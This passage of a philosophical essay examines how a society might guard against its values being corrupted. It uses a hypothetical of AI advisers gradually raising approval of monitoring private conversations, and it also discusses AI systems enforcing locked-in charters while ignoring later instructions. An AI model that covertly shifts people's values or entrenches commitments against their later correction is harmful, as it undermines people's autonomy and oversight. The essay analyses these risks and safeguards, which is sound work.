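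Suppose instead that there are no Sirens, but Ulysses expects that when he passes a harbour where his friends are drinking, he will want to join them more than he wants to go home to his wife. He won't lose his reason. On the standard theory of rational choice, going ashore would be rational, because it would satisfy his strongest preference at the time. The earlier Ulysses can't justify the ropes by saying that he is the sane one, so he needs some other claim to authority.

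### Parfit's nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) looks for such a claim in the case of a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, asks her to revoke the document, and tells her he releases her from her promise.

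Parfit thinks she might reasonably refuse, even though most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always waive a promise made to them. Ulysses can't do so from the mast because extraordinary temptation clouds his judgment, but the nobleman is of sound mind. Parfit's answer relies on the view that a person's survival over time consists in connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These can be stronger or weaker, like the ties that make England today the same nation as medieval England. If the connections are weak enough, the wife may regard her husband as a later self of the man she married, and her promise as one made to the younger self, who no longer exists and so can't release her.

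Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that Parfit also thinks people can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. The wife has also had about twenty years to change, so she may be a new self whom the old promise doesn't bind. Beck adds that if the man's loss of his ideals is like a death, it ended the marriage, and she is now a widow with no power over the document. If the connections between the earlier and later selves have only weakened, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her, and nobody knows how to weigh the two.

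The objection about binding other selves is even stronger for a society, because many of the people who vote on monitoring after thirty years will literally be different people, some of them born after the law passed. If a greater change in values makes the later people more like strangers, it also weakens the earlier people's right to bind them.

Suppose instead that the young nobleman despises the peasants, signs a document that will evict them all, and makes his wife promise never to let him relent. In middle age he comes to see them as his equals and begs her to revoke the document. Parfit's reasoning about selves and promises applies just as well here, but few readers will want her to keep her word. We probably sympathize with her refusal in the original case in large part because we approve of giving the land away.

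### Whether a person's former values still matter

Doctors face a similar problem when illness changes a patient's values. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, retells the case of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had earlier signed an advance directive, which gives instructions for a time when the patient can no longer decide. In this scenario, she had refused all but palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought such a life would lack what made life worthwhile. If Margo then caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to decide whether to treat it.

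Dworkin thought that the earlier wishes should prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that he distinguished people's interest in having enjoyable experiences from their interest in having the things they value come about. We can serve the second kind of interest after a person has stopped caring, for example by preserving a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake. Dworkin argued that a patient's most important interests are still the ones she defined for herself before she lost the ability to act from her own convictions.

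Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that doctors must decide for the patient in front of them, whose past they can't affect. She thinks it is nonsense to say that dignity and privacy, which matter to most people, affect the well-being of a patient who can no longer understand them. Others would let a patient's present wishes count at a lower level of ability. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that a patient who still values anything, such as her ties to her family, keeps her authority even if she needs help to act on those values. Seana Shiffrin thinks the ability to make choices is enough. Jeff McMahan thinks that people's concern for their future selves should weaken as their psychological connections to those selves weaken, but he still gives priority to the earlier self in some of the most severe cases.

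The citizens who approve of monitoring hold jobs, follow arguments and act on their convictions. Even Dworkin, who gives earlier values more authority than anyone else in this dispute, would let competent people like them revise their views. His argument therefore doesn't support a law that binds competent voters to their earlier views.

In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall proposes a more useful test. He asks whether a person is answerable for losing a value, meaning that it would make sense to ask why they changed their mind. They are answerable if they can still understand and appreciate why they once held it. In one example, Mr. Amato used to prize privacy but now walks half-dressed around his care home without minding. If dementia has destroyed his ability to feel why privacy mattered, he hasn't revised his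 old view, and it still bears on what is good for him, alongside the things he enjoys now. In another, Don wanted to remain a bachelor but is now a contented husband and father. His old view seems alien to him, but he can still see what appealed to him about it, so his present values replace it.

If the citizens can explain what private conversation was good for and still prefer monitoring, they resemble Don. But if they can't make sense of the archived interview in which a woman said that couples need somewhere to say things they don't mean, they resemble Mr. Amato on this point, however capable they are otherwise.

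The test has limits here. Franklin-Hall writes about one person's well-being, not about laws, and explicitly sets manipulation aside. A skilled manipulator might leave people able to appreciate the old reasons but make them give those reasons too little weight. The test also doesn't cover citizens who grew up with the advisers, because they never held the old value and so have no earlier view to return to.

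### Self-binding in psychiatry

People with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, are often in a position much closer to Ulysses's. In a self-binding directive, the patient instructs clinicians to overrule his or her refusal of treatment during a future severe episode. Some jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for these directives in law.

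*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it. Among them, 565 gave reasons that could be analysed, including 463 supporters and 65 opponents.

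Among those supporters, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not when well. About half the opponents had practical worries, such as that a plan could go out of date. Two in five said their thinking during an episode could be valid, and the same proportion said overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One opponent enjoyed mania and found it productive, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway.

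Only about 6% of the people on the list responded, and the question first told them that some people think self-binding is a good idea, so true support among patients may be lower than 77%. The supporters' reasons are more informative than the percentage. Many had been through several episodes and knew from experience how differently they thought when ill. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services. Most supporters also seemed to assume that a directive should take effect only once they had lost the capacity to decide, and they expected that loss to be clear.

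When a whole society's values have been corrupted, it has usually not recovered from such an episode before. It has no clinicians who escaped the influence, and its citizens would pass any ordinary test of capacity. So the opponents' view that later thinking may be valid is harder to dismiss in the monitoring case than in a severe manic episode.

### Can a society tie itself to the mast?

Many countries entrench parts of their constitutions, which means making them harder to change than ordinary laws. Elster's first book came close to describing this as a society binding itself, but he later changed his mind. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) describes the influence of a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors never try to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than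 his old view.

Elster's *Ulises revisitado*, an essay in Spanish, gives an example from the French Revolution of a constitution binding someone other than its makers. Because Louis XVI had massed troops around Versailles in July 1789, while the constituent assembly was meeting there, the constitution of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king took no part in that decision. Similarly, a 51% majority of delegates that expects to lose its majority can protect a law it favours by requiring a 67% vote to repeal it. Elster does accept some cases as real self-binding, such as the Hungarian assembly's creation in 1989–90 of a court that could strike down parliament's laws.

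The gambler can rely on the casino's doorman to keep him out, but Elster points out that, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, nothing outside a society can hold it to its commitments. When India's supreme court has struck down laws as unconstitutional, for example, parliament has regularly responded by amending the constitution.

Even a binding that held might lack authority. In a letter of 1789 to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to control it after death. He concluded that constitutions should expire with the people who made them. *Law and Disagreement*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, raises another objection. Suppose a drinker gives a friend her car keys for the night, and then her baby falls ill when nobody else is fit or licensed to drive.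 The friend has to decide whether to return the keys, so the outcome depends on the friend's judgment as well as the drinker's earlier decision. Judges who apply an old constitution to cases its drafters never imagined also have to use their own judgment. In the monitoring case, the judges would also have spent thirty years consulting the advisers.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. Holmes answers that constitutional rules restrain people but also enable them to govern themselves, much as the rules of grammar enable them to speak. If voters could reopen the question of how to count votes whenever they lost, they would never decide anything. Waldron replies that choosing a procedure isn't really precommitment, because its purpose is not to rule out a particular result.

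Holmes's defence therefore supports entrenching elections and free debate better than it supports entrenching an earlier generation's answer to a moral question. Monitoring private conversations is a problem because they may be part of free debate. People who fear that a listener will flag their doubts can't easily discuss whether to switch the listener off. That is a reason to protect some private conversations even if earlier generations were no wiser than later ones.

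### Four strengths of binding

To compare kinds of binding law, suppose that approval of monitoring rises steadily from 20% to 80% over the thirty years, reaching a majority in year 15. Suppose too that, if the change is progress, monitoring saves 40 children's lives a year.

| Law passed before the advisers arrived | If the change was corrupt | If the change was progress |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm: a public inquiry once approval has risen by 20 points | Monitoring still begins in year 15 unless the inquiry changes people's minds | The cost of the inquiry |
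| Delay: two votes, five years apart | Monitoring begins in year 20 unless people recover first | 200 deaths |
| Supermajority: two-thirds of voters must agree | Monitoring begins in year 23 | About 330 deaths |
| Veto: a ban that nobody may amend | Monitoring never becomes lawful, if people respect the ban | 40 more deaths every year |

The alarm would go off in year 10, when approval reached 40%. If the change was progress, the alarm would do little harm, although people might start ignoring alarms after a few false ones. If the change was corrupt, the alarm's value would depend on what the inquiry could find. Inquiry members who relied on their own judgment and the advisers' reports would probably reassure everyone, and monitoring would begin on time with an official endorsement.

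Real constitutions often use delays. Elster notes that Norway requires one parliament to propose an amendment and another to adopt it. This protects well against a panic after a terrible murder, or against shifts as brief as the one Rahman and colleagues measured. It is much weaker against a steady drift over thirty years. By the second vote in year 20, approval would have risen from 50% to 60%, and people would feel surer than before. A delay helps against drift only if people use the time to recover or to find evidence that the advisers haven't influenced.

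A supermajority rule works well when an influence has reached only some of the population. Shared corruption eventually reaches nearly everyone, so here the rule delays monitoring by a little over eight years. Raising the threshold to 90% would block monitoring even at the end, but only by giving control to the most reluctant tenth of voters, some of whom would oppose any change. Some countries combine supermajorities with delays. In Bulgaria, according to Elster, an amendment needs three-quarters of the assembly in votes on three different days. If it gets only two-thirds, it may return after at least two months and then pass with two-thirds.

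A veto gives the most protection against corruption and does the most harm if the change is progress. Germany's constitution puts its basic rights beyond amendment, but Elster observes that the article listing the protected clauses doesn't list itself, so it could itself be amended. Even a ban without this gap would need people to enforce it. If the ban were on monitoring, judges who approved of monitoring might decide that it doesn't cover a device that reacts only to screams, and 80% of the population might agree.

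The strength of the law should also depend on what it prevents. Wrongly starting monitoring would do much less harm if voters could later switch it off than if it made organised opposition impossible. A sensible law might let a simple majority approve a two-year trial in one city, but require both a long delay and a supermajority before anyone could abolish private channels everywhere.

### Binding people to bad values

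A binding commitment protects whatever its authors believe, including their mistakes. For example, the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Suppose supporters of monitoring reach two-thirds in year 23 and write monitoring into the constitution, so that repeal also needs two-thirds. If people later recover and 60% turn against monitoring, it stays. Letting a simple majority end monitoring would prevent this, but the rule would still favor its writers' values, which might have been the bad ones.

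AI could make such commitments much harder to escape by supplying the mast that Elster thought societies lacked. If people gave AI systems control of the courts, the police and the power grid, with orders to enforce a charter and ignore later instructions to change it, voters might have no practical way to break their commitment. In the 2021 exchange with Wei Dai, Paul Christiano favored "paternalistic" restrictions on some binding commitments that AI might otherwise make possible, hoping to prevent this kind of lock-in. He thought totalitarian government, which people usually associate with lock-in, was a small part of the risk and that a global democracy might be no safer.

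Christiano did not list the commitments he would restrict, and he didn't oppose all commitments. In the same exchange he discussed binding agreements to respect property and never go to war. He doubted that people could understand the future well enough to agree directly on how to divide up space, and found it easier to see how they could agree on a process for deciding that left room for surprises. This suggests allowing commitments that keep people safe and able to reconsider, while restricting those that fix a final answer. Some commitments would be hard to classify, as the case of private conversation shows.

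Restrictions would also have a drawback. A society that correctly foresaw its own corruption would lose its most reliable protection, just as the young nobleman would if the law stopped him from using an executor more steadfast than his wife. The restrictions would themselves have to bind later generations, but Elster concluded in *Ulysses and the Sirens* that later generations have no obligation to feel bound by earlier ones and no right to bind those that follow. A generation in shared corruption might readily accept the first half of that conclusion, repeal the restrictions, and then lock in its own values because it was certain they were right.

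## Reference populations that were not exposed to the change

A binding law leaves the decision about monitoring to people who lived before the advisers. A society could instead consult a reference population, a group of people alive today who never used the advisers. The cult member's sister is a reference population with one member. Unlike people whose views survive only in an archive, members of a reference population can answer new questions and react to new facts.

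The same idea applies to human enhancement, which means using technology to improve abilities that are not impaired. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement radical if it raises abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, argues that radical enhancement would change the values people later used to judge the decision to enhance. People who had declined enhancement might still hold the old values.

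### Measuring the effect of exposure

Suppose that a few farming districts in the monitoring case never took up the advisers, and that pollsters surveyed them alongside everyone else.

| Group | Approval at the start | Approval thirty years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed majority | 20% | 80% | +60 points |
| Unexposed districts | 22% | 40% | +18 points |

Approval rose by 60 points among the majority, but it also rose by 18 points in the districts, perhaps because everyone had heard about the same child murders. Subtracting 18 from 60 leaves 42 points that might be credited to the advisers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Because it compares changes, it doesn't matter that the districts started out 2 points higher.

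The advisers account for the 42 points only if approval would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. City dwellers hear more violence through the walls, so perhaps their approval would have risen by 30 points without the advisers, in which case the advisers added only 30. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the advisers, but they can check whether approval in the two groups moved together in the decades before the advisers arrived.

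Even a perfect comparison would show only that exposure had an effect, not that the effect was bad. Advisers that taught people how often parents hurt their children out of earshot could have produced the same 42 points as advisers that wore people down. In the first case, much of the change might be in people's factual beliefs rather than their values.

### What divided Germany can show

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under communism and West Germans did not, although neither group had chosen the division. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used West Germans as a control group. Their data came from a household survey in which people said, in 1997 and 2002, who should be responsible for financial security in five situations, including unemployment, illness and old age. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise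 similar West Germans to choose the state. About a quarter of the gap arose because the East was poorer and gained from redistribution.

The gap was larger among people who had spent longer under communism. It ranged across questions from 21 to 49 points for people born in 1930 or earlier, and from 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975, who had known communism only as children and young teenagers. In West Germany, by contrast, older people tended to want less from the state than younger people did.

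The gap had narrowed by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification if it kept narrowing at that rate. But East Germans still favored the state more in 2017, and individuals had on average hardly converged since 2002. Even among people born after reunification, those with East German parents favored the state more than those with West German parents. So someone born after an influence ends can still have been exposed to it.

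The comparison is weaker because nobody surveyed these attitudes before 1945, so there are no starting figures like the 20% and 22% in the monitoring case. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two populations already differed before the country was divided. The border followed old provincial boundaries. In the election of December 1924, the Communist Party won about 10% of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 5% in those that became West Germany. Left-wing parties together won 41% in the East and 25% in the West. Protestants in the East were also less likely than those in the West to take communion, decades before any communist government discouraged it.

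About a fifth of East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left probably liked communism less than those who stayed, and later surveys counted them as West Germans. Their move could therefore have widened the gap from both sides.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln partly answer this. The gap narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and they found that about two-thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their minds and a third from the young replacing the old. If the gap came only from this kind of sorting, individuals should have kept their attitudes after reunification. The finding is good evidence that communism changed some attitudes, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. It also doesn't show whether East Germans had learned to value solidarity or had absorbed propaganda, and people's answers to that will probably depend on their own politics.

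### Television and the Amish

Researchers can make a better comparison when an influence reaches different places at different times, because they can observe each place before and after it arrives. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed women in Indian villages from 2001 to 2003, as cable television was spreading. After cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, and less likely to prefer sons to daughters, relative to women in villages where access to cable had not changed. Some women may only have learned which answers educated visitors liked to hear. If their values did change, most readers will think they improved.

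Something similar may be possible with AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how AI affects people's performance at tasks. One pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway, so researchers who coordinated with them could compare early and late recipients at little cost. The same design could also measure values, but only until the last group received the product.

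Some communities stay apart for much longer. Among the Amish, a Christian group in North America, each local church decides which technologies to allow, and a church might permit a telephone in a shed by the road but forbid one in the house. People raised Amish choose as adults whether to join the church. Roughly 85% do, and the departure of the rest can change the community's average opinion even if nobody changes their mind.

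Suppose that 30 of every 100 young people in the farming districts approve of monitoring, and that 15 move to the city, including 12 of the approvers. Of the 85 who stay, 18 approve. Approval in the districts has fallen from 30% to 21% only because of who left, so a comparison with the city would exaggerate the advisers' effect.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reduced this problem by classifying people by where they had lived before reunification, regardless of where they lived afterwards. Seven percent of the East Germans in their sample had moved west. Those who had stayed in the East differed from West Germans at least twice as much as the movers did. Living in the West may have changed the movers, or they may have been different before they left. Researchers in the monitoring case could likewise track people who left the districts, but those people would already have used the advisers.

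### How the unexposed stop being unexposed

People in the districts sell vegetables to city dwellers, marry them and watch their films. If this contact caused 10 of the 18 points by which approval rose in the districts, other causes account for only 8 points, and the advisers' real effect on the majority was 52 points rather than 42. Such spillover makes an influence look weaker than it is. If contact had raised approval in the districts to 80% as well, the estimated effect would have been 2 points, even though the influence had reached everyone. A small difference between the groups is therefore poor evidence that an influence was harmless.

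Paskov and colleagues found that spillover is already a problem in short AI trials. One expert expected much more cheating than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Others suggested lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups physically apart, or promising not to penalise anyone who later admits to having used AI. These measures might work for an afternoon or a month, but they would be much harder to apply to whole families for thirty years.

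It can also be unclear what counts as unexposed. Another expert noted that people in a control group always have some technology, and that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Farmers who refuse the advisers may still buy tractors whose manuals an adviser wrote. In the short story from Asimov Press, an institute advertises for unmodified humans and attracts conspiracy theorists and survivalists. None of them qualifies, because even people who grow their own food have been drinking cleaner water and planting more nutritious seeds. The story is satire, but real people who refuse an adviser that all their neighbours use probably also differ from those neighbours in other ways, such as how much they trust institutions.

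The reference population can also change for unrelated reasons. Between 1997 and 2002, West Germans became more favorable to the state on three of the five questions. Anyone who tracked only the gap between East and West Germans could have mistaken some of this shift for a change in the East. In the districts, a popular preacher might persuade people to oppose listening devices, or a murder in one village might lead people to support them. Surveying several unexposed groups that have little contact with one another would help, because the same local event is unlikely to affect all of them.

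Finally, the districts depend on the majority. They use its hospitals, and its parliament decides whether they may keep living without the advisers. If banks began to require an adviser's assessment for every loan, many farmers would have to accept the advisers or sell their farms. Agar warns in *Humanity's End* that a world divided between radically enhanced and ordinary humans could end in tyranny over the ordinary ones. Even much milder dependence could distort the comparison. Farmers who rely on subsidies may politely tell the government's pollsters that monitoring sounds sensible, while others may reject it because refusing what city people like has become part of their identity.

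### Can people judge what they have not experienced?

Even a perfectly isolated group might judge badly. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we should ask people who have experienced two pleasures which is better. If a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates about the good life, Mill wrote, it is because "they only know their own side of the question." The same is true of the farmers, since none of them has gone to sleep knowing that a device would call for help if a drunken husband came home angry.

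An example from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) illustrates this objection. A tribe of Australopithecus, a small-brained relative of modern humans, debates whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe might have worried about the risks, but it could hardly have foreseen literature, music or humor. If it had left a few members unenhanced as a reference population, they would have been very poor judges of whether poetry was worth having.

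The German comparison has the same problem. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if the state really had provided better in some areas, West Germans should have come to prefer state provision in those areas too, unless they lacked information. But West Germans had never lived under East Germany's system, so it is hard to rule out that they did.

Relying on experience is a serious problem here because, under shared corruption, the people with experience are the ones whose judgment is in doubt. Mill's account partly recognises this. He required competent judges to be equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both pleasures, and he thought people could lose their capacity for the higher ones through neglect. Citizens who can no longer feel what was good about an unguarded conversation, as Mr. Amato could no longer feel why privacy mattered, would fail Mill's test. The farmers would fail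 too, because they lack the experience, so perhaps nobody would pass.

The farmers and the city dwellers might also each prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose what they already had, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. If attitudes to monitoring worked like this, farmers would prefer privacy and city dwellers would prefer monitoring, regardless of which was better.

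Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this bias by asking people who think raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. Those who say yes should explain why the present level is better than slightly higher or lower ones. We could ask a farmer who opposes more listening whether the police should lose their existing power to tap a suspect's phone with a judge's permission. If he objects to that too, he should explain why, and he may have a good reason, such as that the judge's permission prevents most abuses. We should ask city dwellers the same question about their own level of monitoring.

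Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of answering it. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less decisive for large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie between the old level and the new one. Going from occasional phone taps to a device in every kitchen is a large change, so the test may expose some careless objections to monitoring without settling whether monitoring is good.

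People who have lived in both places may be more useful. If people merely prefer what they currently have, those who moved from the districts to the city should favor monitoring, and those who moved the other way should favor privacy. If nearly everyone who has spent several years in each place prefers privacy, whichever came first, habit can't easily explain that, and neither can the advisers' influence, which would have pushed them toward monitoring. If they nearly all prefer monitoring, that could mean that monitoring is better, or that the advisers' influence lasts after people stop using them. Movers' preferences are therefore stronger evidence when they go against the change than when they support it. Movers are also self-selected, so researchers would want to know why they moved.

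Allen Buchanan's work on enhancement offers some hope that people who have undergone a change can still reason with people who haven't. As Blackford reports, Buchanan argues that we seem to have a standard of goodness somewhat independent of human nature, because we can judge that nature to be partly good and partly bad. Enhanced and unenhanced people might also share standards that the enhancement had not altered, such as a dislike of pointless pain. But Blackford notes that Buchanan doesn't explain where the standard comes from, so we can't assume that a particular influence would leave it unchanged.

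All this limits how much weight the farmers' overall verdict deserves. Suppose they would reject 80% of corrupt changes but also 70% of sound ones, because they dislike most things that come from the city. Their rejection would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 in favor of corruption, enough to raise a 50% probability of corruption to only about 53%. So even though the advisers didn't influence the farmers' judgment, it could still be too indiscriminate to be very useful evidence.

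### What outsiders can still judge

Farmers can judge some narrower questions without knowing what life with the advisers is like, such as whether people kept their promises. If the government said that kitchen devices would delete recordings after a month and now keeps them for ten years, a farmer can compare the original announcement with the current rules. City dwellers could do this too, but they may no longer think the difference matters, and so may never look.

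Outsiders can also investigate how the change happened. They could ask whether the company told users that it had made the advisers favor safety, and whether critics had a fair chance to reply. Even without having used an adviser, the farmers could notice that a public debate on monitoring included only speakers the advisers had recommended.

People who were not exposed to the change are the best witnesses to its effects on themselves. A woman from the districts may find that her brother in the city now changes the subject whenever she complains on the phone about the police, and that the device in his kitchen records her visits without her consent. She knows what it is like to lose her brother's confidence, so her evidence about that should count heavily. Her evidence about what his wife has gained from the device should count lightly, because she may know much less about it.

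These narrower judgments are less satisfying than a verdict on whether society has been corrupted, but people on both sides can check them. A city dweller who thinks the farmers are backward can still read the old announcement and see that they are right about the ten years.

### The price of keeping people unexposed

Adults may choose to live without the advisers, and many Amish adults already make comparable choices for reasons of their own. Giving informed consent to being part of a comparison is harder. People might need to try the advisers for a while to understand what they are giving up, and then they would no longer be unexposed. They also need to be free to change their minds. If 3% of the original residents left the districts each year and nobody replaced them, only about 40% would remain after thirty years, and those who remained would be increasingly unlike those who had left.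 A government could preserve a better comparison by making it difficult to leave, but it would then be keeping people in an experiment against their will.

Children can't consent to being a reference population. In the Asimov Press story, researchers propose to raise children from archived embryos in sealed environments, on pre-industrial diets and without screens, so that scientists will have normal humans to study. The institute abandons the plan after ethicists object and someone leaks it. Even people who doubt the value of enhancement can see that it is wrong to raise a child mainly as a standard for measuring others.

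Agar's standard for enhancements could also apply to parents who keep their children away from a technology because they think it harmful. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, describes Agar's earlier argument that we should defend parents' use of enhancements that enrich their children's life plans rather than constrain them. A childhood without the advisers might enrich a child's life by leaving room for private friendships, but it might constrain the child later if every employer expected fluency with them. In a similar dispute in 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have considered what the children wanted.

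Withholding a benefit to protect a comparison can seriously harm people. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men with syphilis without properly treating them, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. In the monitoring case, if monitoring saves 40 children a year nationwide and the districts have 5% of the country's children, about two more children would die there each year without it. The government could at least say that it was respecting the residents' choice if they had rejected monitoring, but not if it had kept monitoring out for the sake of the data.

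A society could reduce what the districts give up by offering them some of AI's benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* distinguishes enhancement from treatment, such as corticosteroids that restore an allergic person's normal breathing. Doctors in the districts might use AI to diagnose cancer, for example, while families went on settling their quarrels without it. The comparison would be less clean, but it would still be informative if AI influenced people's values mainly through everyday conversation.

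Places that will get the advisers later anyway raise fewer of these problems, since nobody has to withhold the advisers from them for the sake of a comparison. But their residents would remain unexposed for only a few years, so researchers would need to agree on what to ask and survey them before the first release.

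## Parallel reflection processes kept apart

A group that spends years working out what its society should value is running a reflection process, which could go wrong without the group noticing. One proposed safeguard is to have several groups with similar starting values reflect at the same time, without contact, and then to compare their conclusions. If a bad argument persuades one group, people in the others may still be able to see what is wrong with it.

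### Setting up the groups

Suppose a foundation in the monitoring case recruits ten groups of fifty people and gives them five years to decide how much private conversation matters. It first has to choose how similar the groups' starting values should be. If all ten begin with nearly the same values, any later difference between them must have arisen during the five years, which makes disagreement informative. Agreement is less informative, because a mistake in the shared starting point will reach every group. Starting the groups far apart makes agreement stronger evidence but makes disagreement harder to interpret.

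Keeping the groups apart protects best against things that go wrong during the reflection. If the foundation recruits everyone after thirty years with the advisers, any corruption will have happened before the isolation began, and the ten groups may do little more than repeat the survey at great expense. The foundation should therefore start some groups before the advisers arrive, or recruit some from the farming districts.

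Isolation has to block more than visits and phone calls. Ten groups that consult the same AI model can all pick up the same bias from it, even if ten companies sell it under different names. A shared reading list or facilitator could have the same effect. News that seven groups are leaning towards monitoring would put pressure on the other three, and so would a hint about which answer the foundation hopes for.

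Every few months, each group records its verdicts on a fixed set of cases, along with its reasons and what it has been reading, and gives a sealed copy to an archivist. Without these records, a group that changed its mind in year two could sincerely report in year five that it had always held its new view. At the end, the foundation discloses the results in stages, starting with the verdicts alone.

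### How many groups a hundred groups are worth

The case for using many groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, approaching certainty. For example, if each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

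Keeping people apart does not make their errors independent. *Independent Opinions* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Even if these jurors had never spoken to each other, they would tend to make the same mistake on the same day. The weather, the evidence they all hear and the language they all think in are common causes of their opinions.

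A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters:

effective number of groups = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of groups and r is the average correlation between their errors. r is 0 if the groups' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging n independent estimates leaves 1/n of the error variance of a single estimate. If every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging leaves a larger share, (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent groups that would leave the same share.

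| Average correlation of errors (r) | Ten groups count as | A hundred groups count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When r is 0.5, the foundation gains almost nothing by paying for ninety more groups. It would do much better to reduce the correlation.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) shows how a shared adviser produces such correlations. In the model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise uses their own judgment. If the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, r equals the square of that probability, so an r of 0.5 means that groups take the adviser's answer about 71% of the time. If they took it only one time in ten, r would be 0.01, and a hundred groups would count as about fifty independent ones. Occasional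 copying is therefore tolerable if nothing else connects the groups' errors.

The formula assumes that every pair of groups is about equally correlated and that all their errors vary equally. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that, without further assumptions, no single number can capture how correlation affects whether a majority is right. Suppose nine groups are each right 70% of the time. They might form three blocs of three whose members always agree, or each might copy one leader half the time. The average correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is 3 in both cases, but the majority is right 78% of the time with the blocs and 75% with the leader.

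Adding groups can't correct for a common cause that misleads them all, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), under more realistic assumptions, as a group grows, the reliability of its majority approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither. If the evidence and concepts available to everyone have a 70% chance of leading people to the right view of privacy, and otherwise mislead them, the majority of even a million groups will be right only about 70% of the time.

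Forethought expects that advanced AI would let each person run billions of reflection processes, with different starting points and ways of reflecting. But present models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge such things as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main test, the average correlation of their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, so using several developers did not make the errors independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

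*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used the same formula and found that 21 AI judges counted as about 2.6. That panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's did no better than its best judge. Neither study tested moral reflection, so the numbers may not carry over, but both are reasons not to count each AI group as fully independent.

### Programs that failed together

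Engineers tried a version of the parallel design long before anyone proposed it for values. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer uses the output that most versions agree on. Some advocates proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions and treating any output they agreed on as correct. They assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

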